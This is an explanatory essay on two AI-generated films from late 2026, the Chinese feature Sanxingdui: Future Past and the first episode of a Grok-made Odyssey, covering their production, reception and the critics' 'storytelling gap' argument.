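# AI-Generated Films in Late 2026: Sanxingdui, the Grok Odyssey and the Storytelling Gap

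## What happened in late October 2026, and what is the "storytelling gap"?

In an AI-generated film, all the images come from generative models, programs that produce pictures or video from a written description or from other images. People may still write the script, choose among the results, direct and edit. By 2026 short works of this kind were very common on phones in China, but long ones were rare. On 23 October two attempts at a long story were released, a Chinese feature in cinemas and the first episode of an American *Odyssey* online, and neither was well received.

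The Chinese film is *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a 100-minute feature named after an archaeological site in Sichuan province that is famous for its bronze masks. According to *不变的面孔、简化的文明* (2026), a review from the Chinese entertainment outlet 镜像娱乐, an astronaut leaves the year 2090 to warn the past about a runaway AI, overshoots by about three thousand years, and teaches a boy to carve the warning into bronze. A livestreamer in 2045 then has to find the pieces. The producer, Bona Film Group, is better known for live-action war films. *Sanxingdui* was the first AI-made feature in China to obtain a screening permit, the state licence for showing a film to the public, and to sell tickets in cinemas, though it sold very few.

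The American work is seven minutes long and free to watch. Grok Imagine, the video generator of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, released it on X in collaboration with the director Dev Walker and a young production company called Wonder Studios. *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) traces the project to July, when Musk, angry about the casting of Nolan's live-action *Odyssey*, promised a full-length and "historically accurate" version by the end of the year. The financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社) dated the release to 23 October, local time, in *马斯克的AI电影，首秀来了* (2026). 中国侨网's *“纯垃圾”“毫无品味”，马斯克的AI电影被喷爆了* (2026) gives the 24th, perhaps because of the time difference. Viewers and critics mocked the episode within days.

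On 29 October, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the two works together in *Chinese and Elon Musk-linked AI films stumble at box office* (Chen, 2026). The article reported that *Sanxingdui* had taken about 1.42 million yuan ($213,000), that foreign media had dismissed the *Odyssey* episode as slop, and that audiences and people in the industry blamed weak storytelling for both. The headline called this a "storytelling gap", meaning a claimed gap between how good AI-generated images look and how well the films made from them tell a story.

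### From clips to a scene

A generative video model turns text, still pictures or other video into short clips, each a continuous stretch of moving images generated in one go. *上映3日仅收获百万票房，首部AI院线电影为何遇冷？* (孔, 2026), an analysis by the technology writer Kong Yilin, put the clip lengths of mainstream models in 2026 at between 8 and 30 seconds: 8 for Google's Veo 3.1, 15 for Kling and most other Chinese models, and 30 for Seedance 2.5. A shot is the stretch of film between two cuts. An editor might keep only three seconds of a fifteen-second clip as a shot, or cut one clip into several shots.

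Suppose a script has a woman at a kitchen table who hears a knock, goes to the door and finds her brother standing in the rain. The filmmakers generate one clip of the woman looking up from the table, another of her crossing the hall and a third of the brother on the step. An editor trims each to a few seconds and joins them. The audience will see a single event if the woman has the same face and cardigan in the hall as in the kitchen, the light doesn't jump from evening to noon, and the brother's coat is still wet once he is inside. This consistency between shots is called continuity. An ordinary film set has one physical cardigan, whereas a model draws it again for every clip. Filmmakers can supply reference pictures to keep it consistent, but they still have to check the clips.

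The number of joins grows with the length of the film. At 15 seconds per clip, a 100-minute film needs at least 400 clips, and a seven-minute film needs at least 28. Real productions generate far more because much of a model's output is unusable.

### What Feng and Zhang argued

Chen's article draws mainly on two people. Feng Anrong, a director who runs an AI production studio, said the core problem was "the disconnect between content and the market", not the technology. He thought both works relied on the novelty of how they were made and neglected the coherent plot, engaging characters and emotional resonance that popular entertainment has always needed. He said people go to the cinema for a complete and moving story, not a technology demonstration. He added that *Sanxingdui*'s fragmented narrative and loosely connected plot points made it hard to hold an audience's interest.

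There are two claims here, one about craft, that the stories were badly told, and one about demand. Feng returned to the second when he said that a couple of hits cannot revive a whole sector and that the industry has to expand the overall market. Audiences may not want even a well-told film, so evidence for the claim about craft does little to support the claim about demand. Feng also makes AI films for a living, which gives him an interest in blaming scripts and marketing rather than the tools, though he may still be right.

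Zhang Peng, a cultural researcher at Nanjing Normal University, said the *Odyssey* is important for the struggle between humans and gods and the pull of honour, desire and home, not for its clothing and settings. A filmmaker who focuses mainly on historical detail has therefore missed what the poem is about, however accurate the armour. "Technology cannot compensate for weak storytelling," Zhang said, adding that reproducing familiar visual patterns can yield polished images with no creative perspective of their own.

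Zhang also argued that audiences empathise with a character because of the character's choices, sacrifices and fate, not because a real person plays the part. If that is true, the lack of human actors was never the obstacle, and a generated character with a well-written fate should move people as much as a filmed one.

Zhang argued that the recent setbacks expose weaknesses in controlling a long narrative and in how studios organise production, but did not conclude that AI suits only short work. Filmmakers, in Zhang's view, should put creative development ahead of ever more capable models. Zhang was optimistic about the next three to five years, particularly for low- and mid-budget science fiction, fantasy and animation with a distinctive visual world and "tightly controlled creative direction". *Sanxingdui* already fits most of that description. It is science fiction with a visual world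 that few other films share, and *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) gave its budget as $1.5 million. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on creative direction, which is also the hardest condition to check in advance.

Chen's article describes no scene from either work. The only ordinary viewer it cites, a Beijing cinemagoer also surnamed Zhang, found the plot of *Sanxingdui* scattered and noticed a heavy "AI flavor". This is thin evidence for a general diagnosis, and testing that diagnosis requires breaking it into smaller claims.

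### Four parts of storytelling

Chen says a feature needs a narrative that develops, consistent characters, controlled pacing and convincing emotion. This list is a usable start. A film can manage some of these and fail at others.

A plot is connected when its events cause one another. A simple check is to ask why each scene happens when it does, and whether anyone would notice if it were swapped with the next. *Sanxingdui* seems to do badly on this check. 浙江宣传's *首部AI院线长片遇冷，给我们上了一课* (2026), a commentary from the Zhejiang provincial publicity department, criticizes the film's events for turning up one after another like levels in a video game, and calls the collapse of the script more damaging than any technical flaw.

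To a writer, "consistent characters" act from motives the audience can follow, while people working with video models use the phrase to mean that faces stay the same. *Sanxingdui* would do well on a test of facial consistency, but achieving it weakened the story. According to 镜像娱乐, the team gave priority to keeping faces and voices stable for 100 minutes and succeeded, but only by hardly ever changing a character's make-up, hair or clothes, since changes tended to break the image. The heroine spends decades in the ancient kingdom of Shu and comes out with the same young face and the same spacesuit. The script explains her youth by saying that astronauts have had an operation that stops them ageing.

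Pacing depends on how long a film stays with each event and what it leaves out. Kong describes a sequence in *Sanxingdui* where the characters decide to go to a snow-covered mountain and, one cut later, are there. An avalanche hits them, and after another cut they are standing at the entrance to some ruins. The film skips the journey, the search and the recovery, where the characters' relationships might have grown. Kong's explanation is technical. Travel is among the hardest things to generate because it offers no spectacle, yet the person, their clothes, the light and the surroundings must stay consistent for a long time, so leaving it out was the easiest solution. If Kong is right, at least one of the faults that Feng would classify as a content problem began as a limit of the tools.

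Finally, only viewers can report whether a film moves them. One told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui that the film could not break the spell because the spell had never taken hold. The article that quotes this viewer, 文汇网's *《三星堆：未来往事》留下 AI院线电影的第一课* (2026), also bears on Zhang's claim about empathy. In one scene, a king threatens the heroine with a dagger. The script makes her danger and fear clear, but her breathing stays even, so the audience may not feel the threat. Choices and fate were not enough in that scene; her body also had to show fear. According to the article, though, better bodies would not have rescued the film, because technical repairs decide only whether such a film is watchable. Whether it is worth watching depends on story and images together.

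A film also has a storytelling gap only if its images are good and its story is worse. This is plausible for the *Odyssey* episode. 中国侨网 reported that many online commenters thought its pictures better than Musk's earlier AI work, with some sailing shots that could almost pass for real, but attacked its content and its failure to move them. Vargas (2026) made much the same judgement in the title *Grok’s Odyssey is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully*, but also objected to interchangeable faces and robotic performances, which are faults of the image as much as of the storytelling. The case is weaker for *Sanxingdui*. 孔 noted that some viewers admired the bronzes and the royal city of Shu, but 浙江宣传 listed over-smoothed skin, unsteady faces and lips out of step with the dialogue.

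### Two works that are hard to compare

One of these works is a 100-minute paid cinema release, and the other is a seven-minute episode posted free on X. The price difference alone changes what viewers expect. 新周刊's *看完首部AI院线电影，我收回说《牛来》是年度烂片* (2026), a review from the Chinese magazine New Weekly, reports that its reviewer's seat cost 45 yuan and that people online were asking why they should pay at all when AI dramas are free.

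Chen also measured the two failures differently, *Sanxingdui* mainly by its sales and the *Odyssey* episode by its reviews. Reviewers judge what they have watched, whereas people buy tickets before watching. 镜像娱乐 reported that cinemas sold about one seat in a hundred on the opening day of *Sanxingdui*, when hardly anyone could have known whether the plot was coherent. Bad storytelling can reduce later sales through word of mouth, but it cannot easily explain such low sales on the first day.

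Chen wrote that short videos can often rely on striking imagery, and that the trouble starts with features. By that reasoning, a seven-minute film with handsome ships should have avoided the problem. Critics may have judged it as a sample of the full-length film that Musk had promised, or imagery may not be enough for even seven minutes once a film has dialogue and characters. Either way, the film is little evidence of how well this team can control a long narrative, since nobody has yet seen a long one from them. It is also an opening instalment, and later ones may or may not resolve what it sets up.

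Chen called Nolan's *Odyssey* "forthcoming", but it had already been out for three months. *‘The audience is telling the industry something’* (Sataua, 2026) reported on its success in IMAX cinemas on 21 July, and by late October it had grossed $1.79 billion worldwide, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The error does not directly affect the argument about storytelling, but it hides an important difference between the two cases. *Sanxingdui* had no comparable film telling the same story, while people who watched the AI *Odyssey* episode could compare it with Nolan's hugely successful version. Many of them also had opinions about Musk's quarrel with Nolan.

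Global Times is state media, but that matters less than one might expect because the article is blunt about a Chinese flop. State ownership may have encouraged the paper to pair that flop with an American one, which makes the trouble look like a stage everybody is going through, but that is a guess.

Few others paired the two works. Fortune covered both on 27 October, but in separate articles that do not compare them and that lean towards different explanations. Ganglani quoted a scholar on public scepticism about AI in major features, while Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote of a chasm between Silicon Valley bravado and "narrative craft". 财联社 had made the storytelling argument three days before Global Times, but only about the *Odyssey*, saying that producing cinematic shots and telling a story that holds an audience are different tasks. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, made the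 argument about *Sanxingdui* on 10 November. Its commentary, 邵 (2026), *上映票房惨淡！国内首部AI院线电影为何“遇冷”*, attributed the weak story to creating the images first and working out part of the plot backwards from them. It added that the film was not an isolated case, but this referred to other AI productions billed as "firsts", and it did not mention Musk. The storytelling criticism was therefore common, though those who made it do not agree on the cause.

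Closer matches exist. In July, the photography site Fstoppers reported on *Odysseus: The Fall*, a feature-length AI-made *Odyssey* from the London company Fountain 0, which runs 135 minutes and was available to rent for $9.99 rather than shown in cinemas. Other writers compared *Sanxingdui* with *Niu Lai*, a crude animated film that a mother and son made by hand and that also sold cinema tickets in China. The A.V. Club's *China's first fully AI movie fails to generate an audience* puts *Niu Lai*'s cost at $200 and its takings at $10 million, while 新周刊 puts the cost at 50,000 yuan. The film owed its success to jokes about how silly it looks, not to polish and probably not to its plot.

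## How was Sanxingdui made, and what did viewers object to?

Bona had trouble finding a story for this film before it used any AI. In 2022 Sichuan invited the company to make a film about the province, and Jiang Defu, Bona's chief executive, chose Sanxingdui. Its bronzes are famous, but little is known about the people of the ancient kingdom of Shu who cast them. Jiang wanted to make a live-action science fiction film. 罗 (2026), in *成本千万替掉三亿实拍，国内首部AI电影来了*, a long report for the business weekly Economic Observer, gives two reasons why that version was never made. Few written records of Shu survive, so the writers could invent almost anything, and they never found a coherent plot. Live-action science fiction is also slow and expensive to make.

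In *首部拿“龙标”的AI电影票房破50万，100分钟留得住观众吗？*, 石 (2026) reports a shorter explanation from Jiang, that the scenes were too grand to shoot at a reasonable price. Jiang put the cost at 300 million yuan or more. In 上观新闻's *一个人做电影的时代来了！国内首部AI院线电影上映* (2026), the film's producer, Quji Xiaojiang, guessed 800 to 900 million, so there was probably never a firm budget. The missing plot is the more interesting of the two reasons, given what critics later wrote about the film.

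### From a short drama to a feature

In 2023 Jiang suggested using AI to make a preview, to see whether pictures could settle questions the writers had left open. Bona was already trying out the tools elsewhere. *首部AI电影进院线* (LCC_Beta版, 2026) reports that the company used AI that year for some urgently needed set designs and concept art on a television war drama. At the end of 2023 it set up a department for such work, the AIGMS production centre, headed by Quji.

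The early images fell far short of cinema quality, but as they accumulated, the team turned them into a short drama, *Sanxingdui: Future Apocalypse*, released in July 2024 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. According to 环球网's *AI短剧集《三星堆·未来启示录》上线* (2024), it had 13 episodes of three to four minutes each. Aliens invade, ancient sites around the world begin to mutate, and three rival groups enter a digital copy of Shu because Sanxingdui is the only site still unaffected. The China Media Project, which counted 12 episodes, named ByteDance's Jimeng as the AI tool.

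Quji's team was still making the series while people were watching it. According to 七七 (2026), *博纳花两年、投千万，趟出第一部AI院线长片*, an interview with both producers, an episode was due at seven o'clock each day, and Quji would still be changing it at ten to seven while the platform phoned to ask for the file. After the fourth episode, Bona showed the series to a group of science fiction writers in Chengdu. They had so many ideas that the team replaced the last three episodes.

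The series had passed 200 million views by October 2026, and Bona treated its success as proof that audiences liked archaeology mixed with time travel. The series was a weak test of demand for a feature, because its episodes were free, three minutes long and about aliens, while the feature is about a runaway AI.

Bona's chairman, Yu Dong, approved the feature, and work on it began in the second half of 2024. In September 2025 the China Film Administration published a list of projects that included it under animation. Jiang says the film was submitted for review that same month and that at first nobody on the team expected it to pass. Bona announced the screening permit on 27 April 2026. Caixin's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China’s First AI Movie in Theaters* (2026) explained that the film counts as animation because the regulators have no separate category for AI-generated work.

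The team went on changing shots after that, because new video models kept appearing and Quji worried that shots from older ones would look dated by release. 罗 reports that the team replaced about half the shots in the March and May 2026 trailers before the film reached cinemas. On 21 October, two days before the opening, the team was in Chengdu making final adjustments with its technical partner. Quji told 七七 that she would have liked to run the whole film through the newest model the night before release. The producers had to set themselves a cut-off date, because there would always have been a better model to wait for.

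### Tools, team and division of labour

Bona built its own production platform, which it calls the Boka film cloud set. Jiang compares it to an online version of Hengdian, the huge studio complex where Chinese companies shoot costume dramas. The platform contains a digital model of a Shu city that later projects can reuse. Quji describes the platform more carefully, telling 罗 that it is a way of organising work, not an underlying technology. Directors, designers, and camera and sound crew use it to share material. *首部AI院线电影上映！观众：超预期！* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster's finance channel, 央视财经, adds that the team also built the sets and directed the digital actors there.

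The video came from outside models. By release, the film's chief technical supporter was Shengshu, the Beijing company that makes the video model Vidu. Shengshu supplied computing power and assigned a team to solve the film's particular problems. 罗 writes that Bona changed its supporting model twice in two years, which probably explains why Caixin credited ByteDance's tools in April. Caixin also gave the film's length as 90 minutes, ten minutes shorter than it is now.

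Nearly 100 people worked on the film (七七 gives 70 to 80), in 17 trades common to large productions, including writing, directing, art direction, camera, lighting, sound and editing. Many came from games, television or engineering and had never worked on a film. New jobs included casting digital characters and checking that a character's face did not change between shots. The main characters' faces are not built on those of real people. The team designed each character, made portraits in costume and make-up, and trained a model on a large number of pictures of that character. Small groups then checked the film frame by frame, one after another, until nobody could find another fault.

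On an ordinary production, the script comes first, then the storyboard, the shoot and the edit. On Sanxingdui, these all went on at once, and a problem with the images could send everyone back to the script. 罗 gives the example of a scene in which a woman was to walk up to a boy and hug him. The model they had at the time could generate the two standing apart, but the image became garbled when their arms overlapped, and rewording the prompt didn't help. So the writers and the director changed the scene to one that may be just as good, in which the woman stops in front of the boy, they look at each other, and the film cuts to his reaction.

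Bona says in its publicity that the whole film went through more than a hundred iterations. 石 reports that Quji described a hundred-odd small revisions and five large ones, which is more modest and easier to believe.

The makers say that AI generated all of the images and part of the sound, while people decided the direction of the script, the characters, the shots and the pacing. Quji's rule was to give the AI tasks but keep judgement and responsibility with people. As with the hug, those people did not always have a free choice. Cinema audiences see a notice about the AI content just after the permit's dragon seal. According to 新周刊, the notice covers all the images and part of the dubbing, so at least some of the voices are synthetic.

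### The claim to be first

Bona claims that *Sanxingdui* is the first cinema film in China "made using AI technology" to obtain a public screening permit from the China Film Administration, but this is too broad. *Tuan Yuan Ling*, an animation about the two giant pandas that the mainland gave to Taiwan, was promoted as China's first AI-generated animated film. It opened in Chinese cinemas on 28 February 2026, two months before Bona announced the permit for *Sanxingdui*. It must have had a permit too, because a film cannot go on general release in China without one.

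The claim seems to be right, but only with the word "hyperrealistic", which Bona uses on its poster and in some of its other material. *Tuan Yuan Ling* is a cartoon, while the people in *Sanxingdui* are meant to look like filmed human beings. *首部！国产AI超写实电影上院线了* (王, 2026), an article on the technology site 智东西, makes this distinction, but much of the coverage left it out.

### Two versions of the plot

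Anyone who read about the film in advance might have expected a different one. 王 and 紫牛新闻's *5天票房130.4万，首部“龙标”AI院线长片票房遇冷* (2026) repeats a synopsis in which a super-AI has brought the world to the edge of disaster, and an archaeologist discovers that the markings on the Sanxingdui bronzes are binary code and hold the solution. Another synopsis, in 中新经纬's *首部拿到“龙标”AI电影正式上映* (2026), doesn't mention the code. In it, people of the future receive a damaged warning from space and need six Sanxingdui relics to complete it. A young man called Jiang Cheng searches for the relics with a partner and learns that an astronaut, Xi Ling, who does not appear in the first synopsis, once travelled back to ancient Shu.

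According to 镜像娱乐, Xi Ling enters a wormhole after an AI called Superbrain causes a nuclear war, intending to send a message to 2045 by light signal. Only 0.01 per cent of the signal gets through, and this is the damaged warning. She also teaches the boy Cancong, the legendary future king of Shu, to carve the important part of the message on bronze, in what 新周刊 says is binary code. So the signal and the inscriptions are two parts of one message, and Jiang Cheng needs both.

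Accounts of the film still disagree on some details. The synopsis and 荔枝新闻's *AI电影三星堆未来往事票房遇冷，降本不等于创收* (2026), published two weeks after the opening, both give six relics, but 镜像娱乐 counts three bronzes and 紫牛新闻 mentions seven symbols. Jiang Cheng is an archaeologist in the interview with the producers and a livestreamer in 镜像娱乐's review. The many revisions may explain the differences. The film may also be hard to follow on this point, since 镜像娱乐 complains that it never makes clear how the signal and the inscriptions work together.

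Superbrain claims to predict the future, and the rich have chips put in their heads to connect to it. Xi Ling can't connect because of an old brain injury, so the mission falls to her. In Shu, the king of a rival city, Dayi, holds her prisoner for decades, until the grown-up Cancong arrives with an army. Cancong also rides to Egypt with elephants and camels to recover a missing part of her ship, meets a pharaoh called Set and saves a blind boy called Horus. Xi Ling travels with a friendly AI called Boka, which has the same name as Bona's production platform.

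### Who had actually seen it

Some published opinions of the film come from people who had not watched it. 王's article praises the sharp detail in the crowds and calls the dialogue wooden, but it relies on the two trailers, and about half of the shots in those were not in the cinema release. 紫牛新闻 summarises what audiences thought and does not describe a visit to the cinema.

The reviewer from 新周刊 bought a ticket and sat through the film with two other people in the hall. 上观新闻 sent a reporter on opening day. The reviews in 镜像娱乐 and 文汇网 discuss scenes and plot turns that the advance synopses leave out. These four reviews carry the most weight, though they disagree on some points. The 上观新闻 reporter liked the film most, finding it muddled in places but still recognisably a film rather than a string of AI clips.

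Early comments from the public were kinder than the reviews. On the morning after the opening, 王 found that nearly everyone who had commented on Maoyan, a ticketing app, was pleased. They thought the film was better than expected, praised its images and even its narrative logic, and felt that the characters could pass for real actors. People who see an AI film on its first day are probably already curious about AI, so this is not a fair sample. 央视财经 quoted three more cinemagoers. One was overwhelmed by two scenes in which the sky fills with arrows, and another said only that the idea was new and worth trying. 中新经纬 printed the same three remarks word for word, so its report adds no new viewers.

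The Chinese film-rating site Douban had not yet published a score when 镜像娱乐 checked on 24 October, and most of the short comments there called the film cheap and obviously AI-made. By 10 November, 齐鲁晚报's *首部AI院线电影遇冷怎么看* (2026) had summed up the public's complaints, which were that the film was visibly AI, had no sense of living people, and was more showing off than content.

### What they objected to

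Nearly everyone liked the spectacle. 上观新闻 praised the arrival of Xi Ling's ship, which the people of Shu take for a divine bird, and the great sacrifice in their capital. Even 紫牛新闻, in an otherwise negative review, found the bronze trees and the lighting of the futuristic scenes impressive. One viewer in 经视直播's *AI电影三星堆未来往事上映* (2026) would have given the film eight points, and another admired the scriptwriter's imagination.

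The complaints about the plot also begin with that imagination. 浙江宣传 thought the film did so little to prepare for the trip to Egypt and the grafting of Sanxingdui symbols onto Egyptian myth that they looked like a stunt. 上观新闻 found the meeting of Cancong and the pharaoh odd but rather fun, much like the mash-ups people make with AI online. 新周刊 made nearly the opposite objection to 浙江宣传's: a story about good people defeating an evil computer seemed conventional next to free AI micro-dramas, where pets talk and time travellers give health advice to the First Emperor. A plot can be both conventional in outline and chaotic in detail, but a writer would have to fix these faults in different ways.

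文汇网 makes a more precise criticism of how the film uses the symbols on the bronzes. They appear on screen and characters explain what they are for, but the film does not show them again when the heroes finally decode the message. Viewers therefore never get to recognise something they noticed earlier, which is most of the pleasure of a story about a hidden message. The filmmakers could have fixed this with the same video model by planning when each symbol would appear.

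On character, 文汇网's best example is Cancong's choice in Egypt, where he gives up his chance to get a power source for Xi Ling's ship in order to save Horus. The scene should echo Xi Ling's rescue of him as a child, and the choice should be hard, because he and Xi Ling may both die without the power source. But he doesn't hesitate, and Horus soon steals the power source and gives it to him, so the dilemma is resolved before viewers can worry about it.

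镜像娱乐 objects to how the plot portrays the people of Shu as a whole. They make their bronzes because a visitor from the future taught a child to carve signs, which is close to the old theory that aliens were behind Sanxingdui. This fits poorly with the aim stated in the film's synopsis, which is to show Sanxingdui's place in the origins of world civilisation. The review also says the film avoids scenes in which two characters play off each other, because video models struggle to generate exchanges of looks and small reactions. If so, the audience has few chances to see a relationship change.

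Complaints about pacing were partly about cutting. 新周刊's reviewer noticed that the picture changed every second or two, even during ordinary conversation. LCC_Beta版 puts the number of shots at about 2,000, an average of three seconds each over 100 minutes. That is within the two to four seconds that 新周刊 gives for commercial films today. 新周刊 objects that the film cuts at an even rate whatever is happening, whereas a good editor slows down and speeds up with the story.

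The film's look changes far more than its rhythm. 新周刊 lists saturated blue and yellow for the future, grey for space, then green jungle, white snow and yellow desert, with shots that recall *Interstellar*, *The Wandering Earth*, *Oppenheimer* and *Tomb Raider*. Jiang Cheng wears the same shirt, trousers and leather shoes throughout. 上观新闻 also found the quality uneven from scene to scene, though better towards the end, and suspected that the randomness of image generation was the cause. The changes of AI model during production are another likely cause.

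Few of the critics were moved. 镜像娱乐 found the love story alluded to in the title very thin, and 浙江宣传 thought the emotional ties between the characters were weak. Some viewers missed a human touch. Quji responded to this complaint at a film event covered by 何 and 吴 (2026) in *首部AI院线电影《三星堆：未来往事》10月23日上映*, saying the team would listen and was curious to see whether audiences could get used to hyperrealistic AI people. 文汇网 best liked a mock behind-the-scenes sequence after the story ends, in which the digital cast shuffle into position and a director grumbles about the time and the budget. People smiled because they recognised the situation, although no such film set existed.

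The most detailed complaints concern acting. According to 新周刊, the characters move their jaws as if chewing stale bread, and all have the same upturned mouth. Their two main expressions are wide-eyed terror and mild calm, and they press their lips together for anything in between, including anger, thought and resentment. 文汇网 noticed that Jiang Cheng and his companion regularly take a deep breath before speaking in everyday conversation. It also argues that the makers invited this scrutiny by making the characters look nearly real. Audiences quickly accept odd faces in a cartoon, but they compare a nearly real person with people they know, whatever category the regulator has put the film in.

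Even the Maoyan commenters who thought the characters could pass for real actors said the dubbing sounded like AI. 紫牛新闻 reported stilted lines. 新周刊's reviewer was distracted from wondering what Cancong was doing in Egypt by a pharaoh who spoke perfect Mandarin like a newsreader.

Neither producer disputed the general verdict. 文汇报's *蒋德富：现有AI技术仍留遗憾，相信一部会比一部好* (2026) reported that Jiang admitted at a Shanghai screening that AI still left him with regrets. When LCC_Beta版 asked Quji where the biggest financial risk in an AI film lies, she said it was uncertainty about the narrative. In her experience, a script gives some idea of the film, but she can't tell whether the rhythm works or whether people will pay to see it until the film exists.

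## What did the first episode of the Grok Odyssey show?

While Bona spent years looking for a plot to go with the Sanxingdui bronzes, Elon Musk had one of the best-known plots in the world. His company had already tried it out in June 2026, when it posted a two-minute trailer for an imaginary *Odyssey* in the style of a 1970s Hollywood blockbuster. The creator, David Thompson, made it from 36 shots with Grok Imagine Video 1.5, then a new version of the company's video model. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk predicts Grok will start to challenge Hollywood*, Musk shared the post with the comment "Full movies by the end of the year."

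In July, Musk promised to make an *Odyssey* film with Grok. Nolan's film had opened a few days earlier, and Musk had been complaining about its cast for months, particularly Lupita Nyong'o, who is Black and plays both Helen of Troy and her sister Clytemnestra, and Elliot Page, who is transgender. Gizmodo's *@Grok, Can All the Money in the World Buy Good Taste?* reports that Musk first showed interest in paying for a rival version directed by Mel Gibson, then quickly switched to Grok. GamesRadar+'s *Christopher Nolan can rest easy* gives the full wording of the pledge, which was for a film that was "historically accurate" and "true to the art of Homer".

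Musk also linked to a sample of AI-generated footage, and Digital Camera World noted that Odysseus appeared to be wearing foam earplugs in it. In the poem, Odysseus plugs his crew's ears with beeswax before they pass the Sirens but leaves his own open so he can hear their song.

It was never clear what accuracy would mean here. In *Musks Odyssee is 7 minuten AI-slop waar Homerus van zou vloeken*, a review for the Belgian site De FilmBlog, Alexander (2026) asks how anyone could make a historically correct version of a poem about a one-eyed giant and singing women who kill sailors. The promises of historical accuracy and fidelity to Homer also conflict, because a film true to Homer would contain some of his anachronisms. He composed the poem centuries after the Bronze Age in which it is set, and gave his heroes iron axes as well as bronze weapons.

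### The makers and their tool

The film had become a series by the time any of it was released. The announcement of 23 October, which bdnews24.com's *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated ‘Odyssey’* (2026) prints in full, calls the seven minutes "Episode 1 of our Odyssey series" without giving the number of episodes to follow. About fourteen episodes of this length would match the running time of *Sanxingdui*.

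The announcement doesn't list a writer. The director, Dev Walker, specialises in AI film. The filmmaker Justin Hackney and the entrepreneur Xavier Collins founded Wonder Studios in 2025, hoping to make it the AI equivalent of A24, an American company known for distinctive independent films. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the studio has raised more than $15 million, some of it from unnamed people at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

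Specialists with financial backing made the episode, but several reviewers wrote as if nobody had been involved. Caldon (2026), in *A road to nowhere*, a review for the student newspaper The Boar, says outright that nobody made it, and Alexander jokes that Musk came to the fight with only a prompt. A director and a studio must have made many choices, though outsiders can't tell which ones. Bona's producers gave long interviews about *Sanxingdui*, but neither SpaceXAI nor Wonder Studios answered Fortune's request for comment.

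SpaceXAI is the newer name of the company that Global Times calls xAI. Early in 2026, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, agreed to buy xAI. By mid-year Musk was using the combined name publicly, in a statement about user data that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. Willison still writes "xAI" in the same passage, as many people do.

Grok Imagine makes still images and videos from text prompts. When the company launched version 1.0 in February, it advertised clips of up to 10 seconds at 720p, a modest high-definition resolution, with better sound than before. According to the company, Grok Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days (TechSpot, 2026). By October the maximum resolution was 1080p. Quiroz-Gutierrez dates the latest update to July and links to an announcement about "references", which usually means pictures that a user supplies to keep a face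 or object the same.

*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says version 1.0 of the generator matched or beat the leading models on outside benchmarks and cost less than the expensive ones. A poor tool therefore does not obviously explain the episode's faults. However, such benchmarks generally compare single clips, and many of the complaints about the *Odyssey* concern what happens between one shot and the next.

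### Seven minutes of backstory

Alexander describes the plot most fully. Odysseus prepares to leave for Troy, and Penelope gives him a little wooden horse for their son. The film then jumps between army camps and battles, and from a baby in a muddy field to a young Telemachus learning to fight. At some point the Greeks land on the beach at Troy.

Almost all of this happens before Homer's *Odyssey* begins. When the poem opens, Odysseus is still missing twenty years after leaving home, and suitors are using up his property. He tells the most famous adventures later, as a guest at a foreign court. The baby in the field probably comes from a legend that is not in the poem. In that legend, Odysseus pretends to be mad to avoid the war, and a Greek called Palamedes exposes him by putting the infant Telemachus in front of his plough.

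The episode's starting point left a great deal to explain, and the makers explained it in voice-over. The technology site TechCrunch published one of the more careful reviews, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised in *Grok发布AI《奥德赛》七分钟短片，外媒称缺乏艺术性* (2026). The reviewer found the narrated backstory almost endless. After that, one bearded character after another shouts a stiff line.

The faces are hard to tell apart, and the script names only Odysseus. According to Alexander, a viewer who doesn't know Homer has to guess who everyone else is. *Musk's Grok Releases First "Odyssey" Episode* (Franklin, 2026) reports complaints that Penelope looks completely different in each scene. Each fault makes the other worse, because an audience can follow a nameless woman if her face stays the same, and probably one whose face changes if somebody calls her Penelope. *Sanxingdui* had the opposite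 problem, since its makers kept the faces stable by rarely changing the characters' clothes.

The voices are inconsistent too. Alexander heard British accents change region between scenes. This matters more than the common complaint on X that the characters speak modern English. Nolan's characters also speak English, and audiences have long accepted that in films about the ancient world. The complaint counts against Musk's promise of accuracy, but it doesn't identify a flaw in the storytelling.

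Alexander says that characters who aren't speaking stand rigid and stare into the distance until their turn, and that nobody interrupts. Much of the dialogue plays over shots of the backs of heads, which he thinks is a trick to avoid matching lips to words. Directors of ordinary films also cut away from the speaker, but usually to show the listener's reaction, which a shot of the back of a head can't do.

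The editing is very fast. Alexander complains that the makers don't seem to know that a shot can last more than three seconds. At three seconds a shot, seven minutes would contain about 140 shots, which is at least as fast as Thompson's June trailer, with its 36 shots in a little over two minutes. Alexander calls the episode a trailer that believes it is a film, which may be the best short description of what went wrong. A trailer can jump from a camp to a battle to a child with a sword because it only has to promise a story, not show how one event led to another. The makers kept editing this way for seven minutes, long enough for viewers to notice the missing connections.

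One X user said the hard cuts revealed where one prompt ended and the next began. A hard cut is a direct change of shot, without a fade or dissolve. Most cuts in most films are hard cuts, so the user probably noticed that the pictures on either side didn't match. The cuts may not mark separate prompts, since an editor could take three short shots from a single 10-second clip.

### What looked real

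The episode looked better than TechCrunch's reviewer expected. According to Phoenix's summary, the reviewer found it more impressive than other videos Musk had recently posted and conceded that, for a few moments, someone who didn't know better might think they were watching real actors on a real sea. Vargas also credited the tool for its ancient landscapes.

Alexander looked at the sea more closely and noticed that in one shot the sail blows to the left while the water runs to the right. In another, a row of ships advances in a perfectly straight line with motionless oars, as if they had engines. He also found the episode drab, with brown tunics, brown floors and a brown sky. These judgements are compatible, except perhaps about the colour, because a picture of a ship can pass for a photograph at first glance and still make no physical sense on closer inspection, and a three-second shot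 leaves viewers little time to inspect it.

The characters convinced almost nobody. GamesRadar+ mentions stilted delivery and a battle scene that might put viewers to sleep. Franklin quotes the Telegraph's review, which blamed glassy eyes and flat voices for the episode's "zombie-like quality". Hartung (2026), in *Anmelderne slagter Elon Musks AI-udgave af Odysseen*, rounded up the reviews for Danish readers under the verdict "boring and meaningless", and quoted one comparison with a screensaver, which is apt because a screensaver can look good without making viewers wonder what will happen next.

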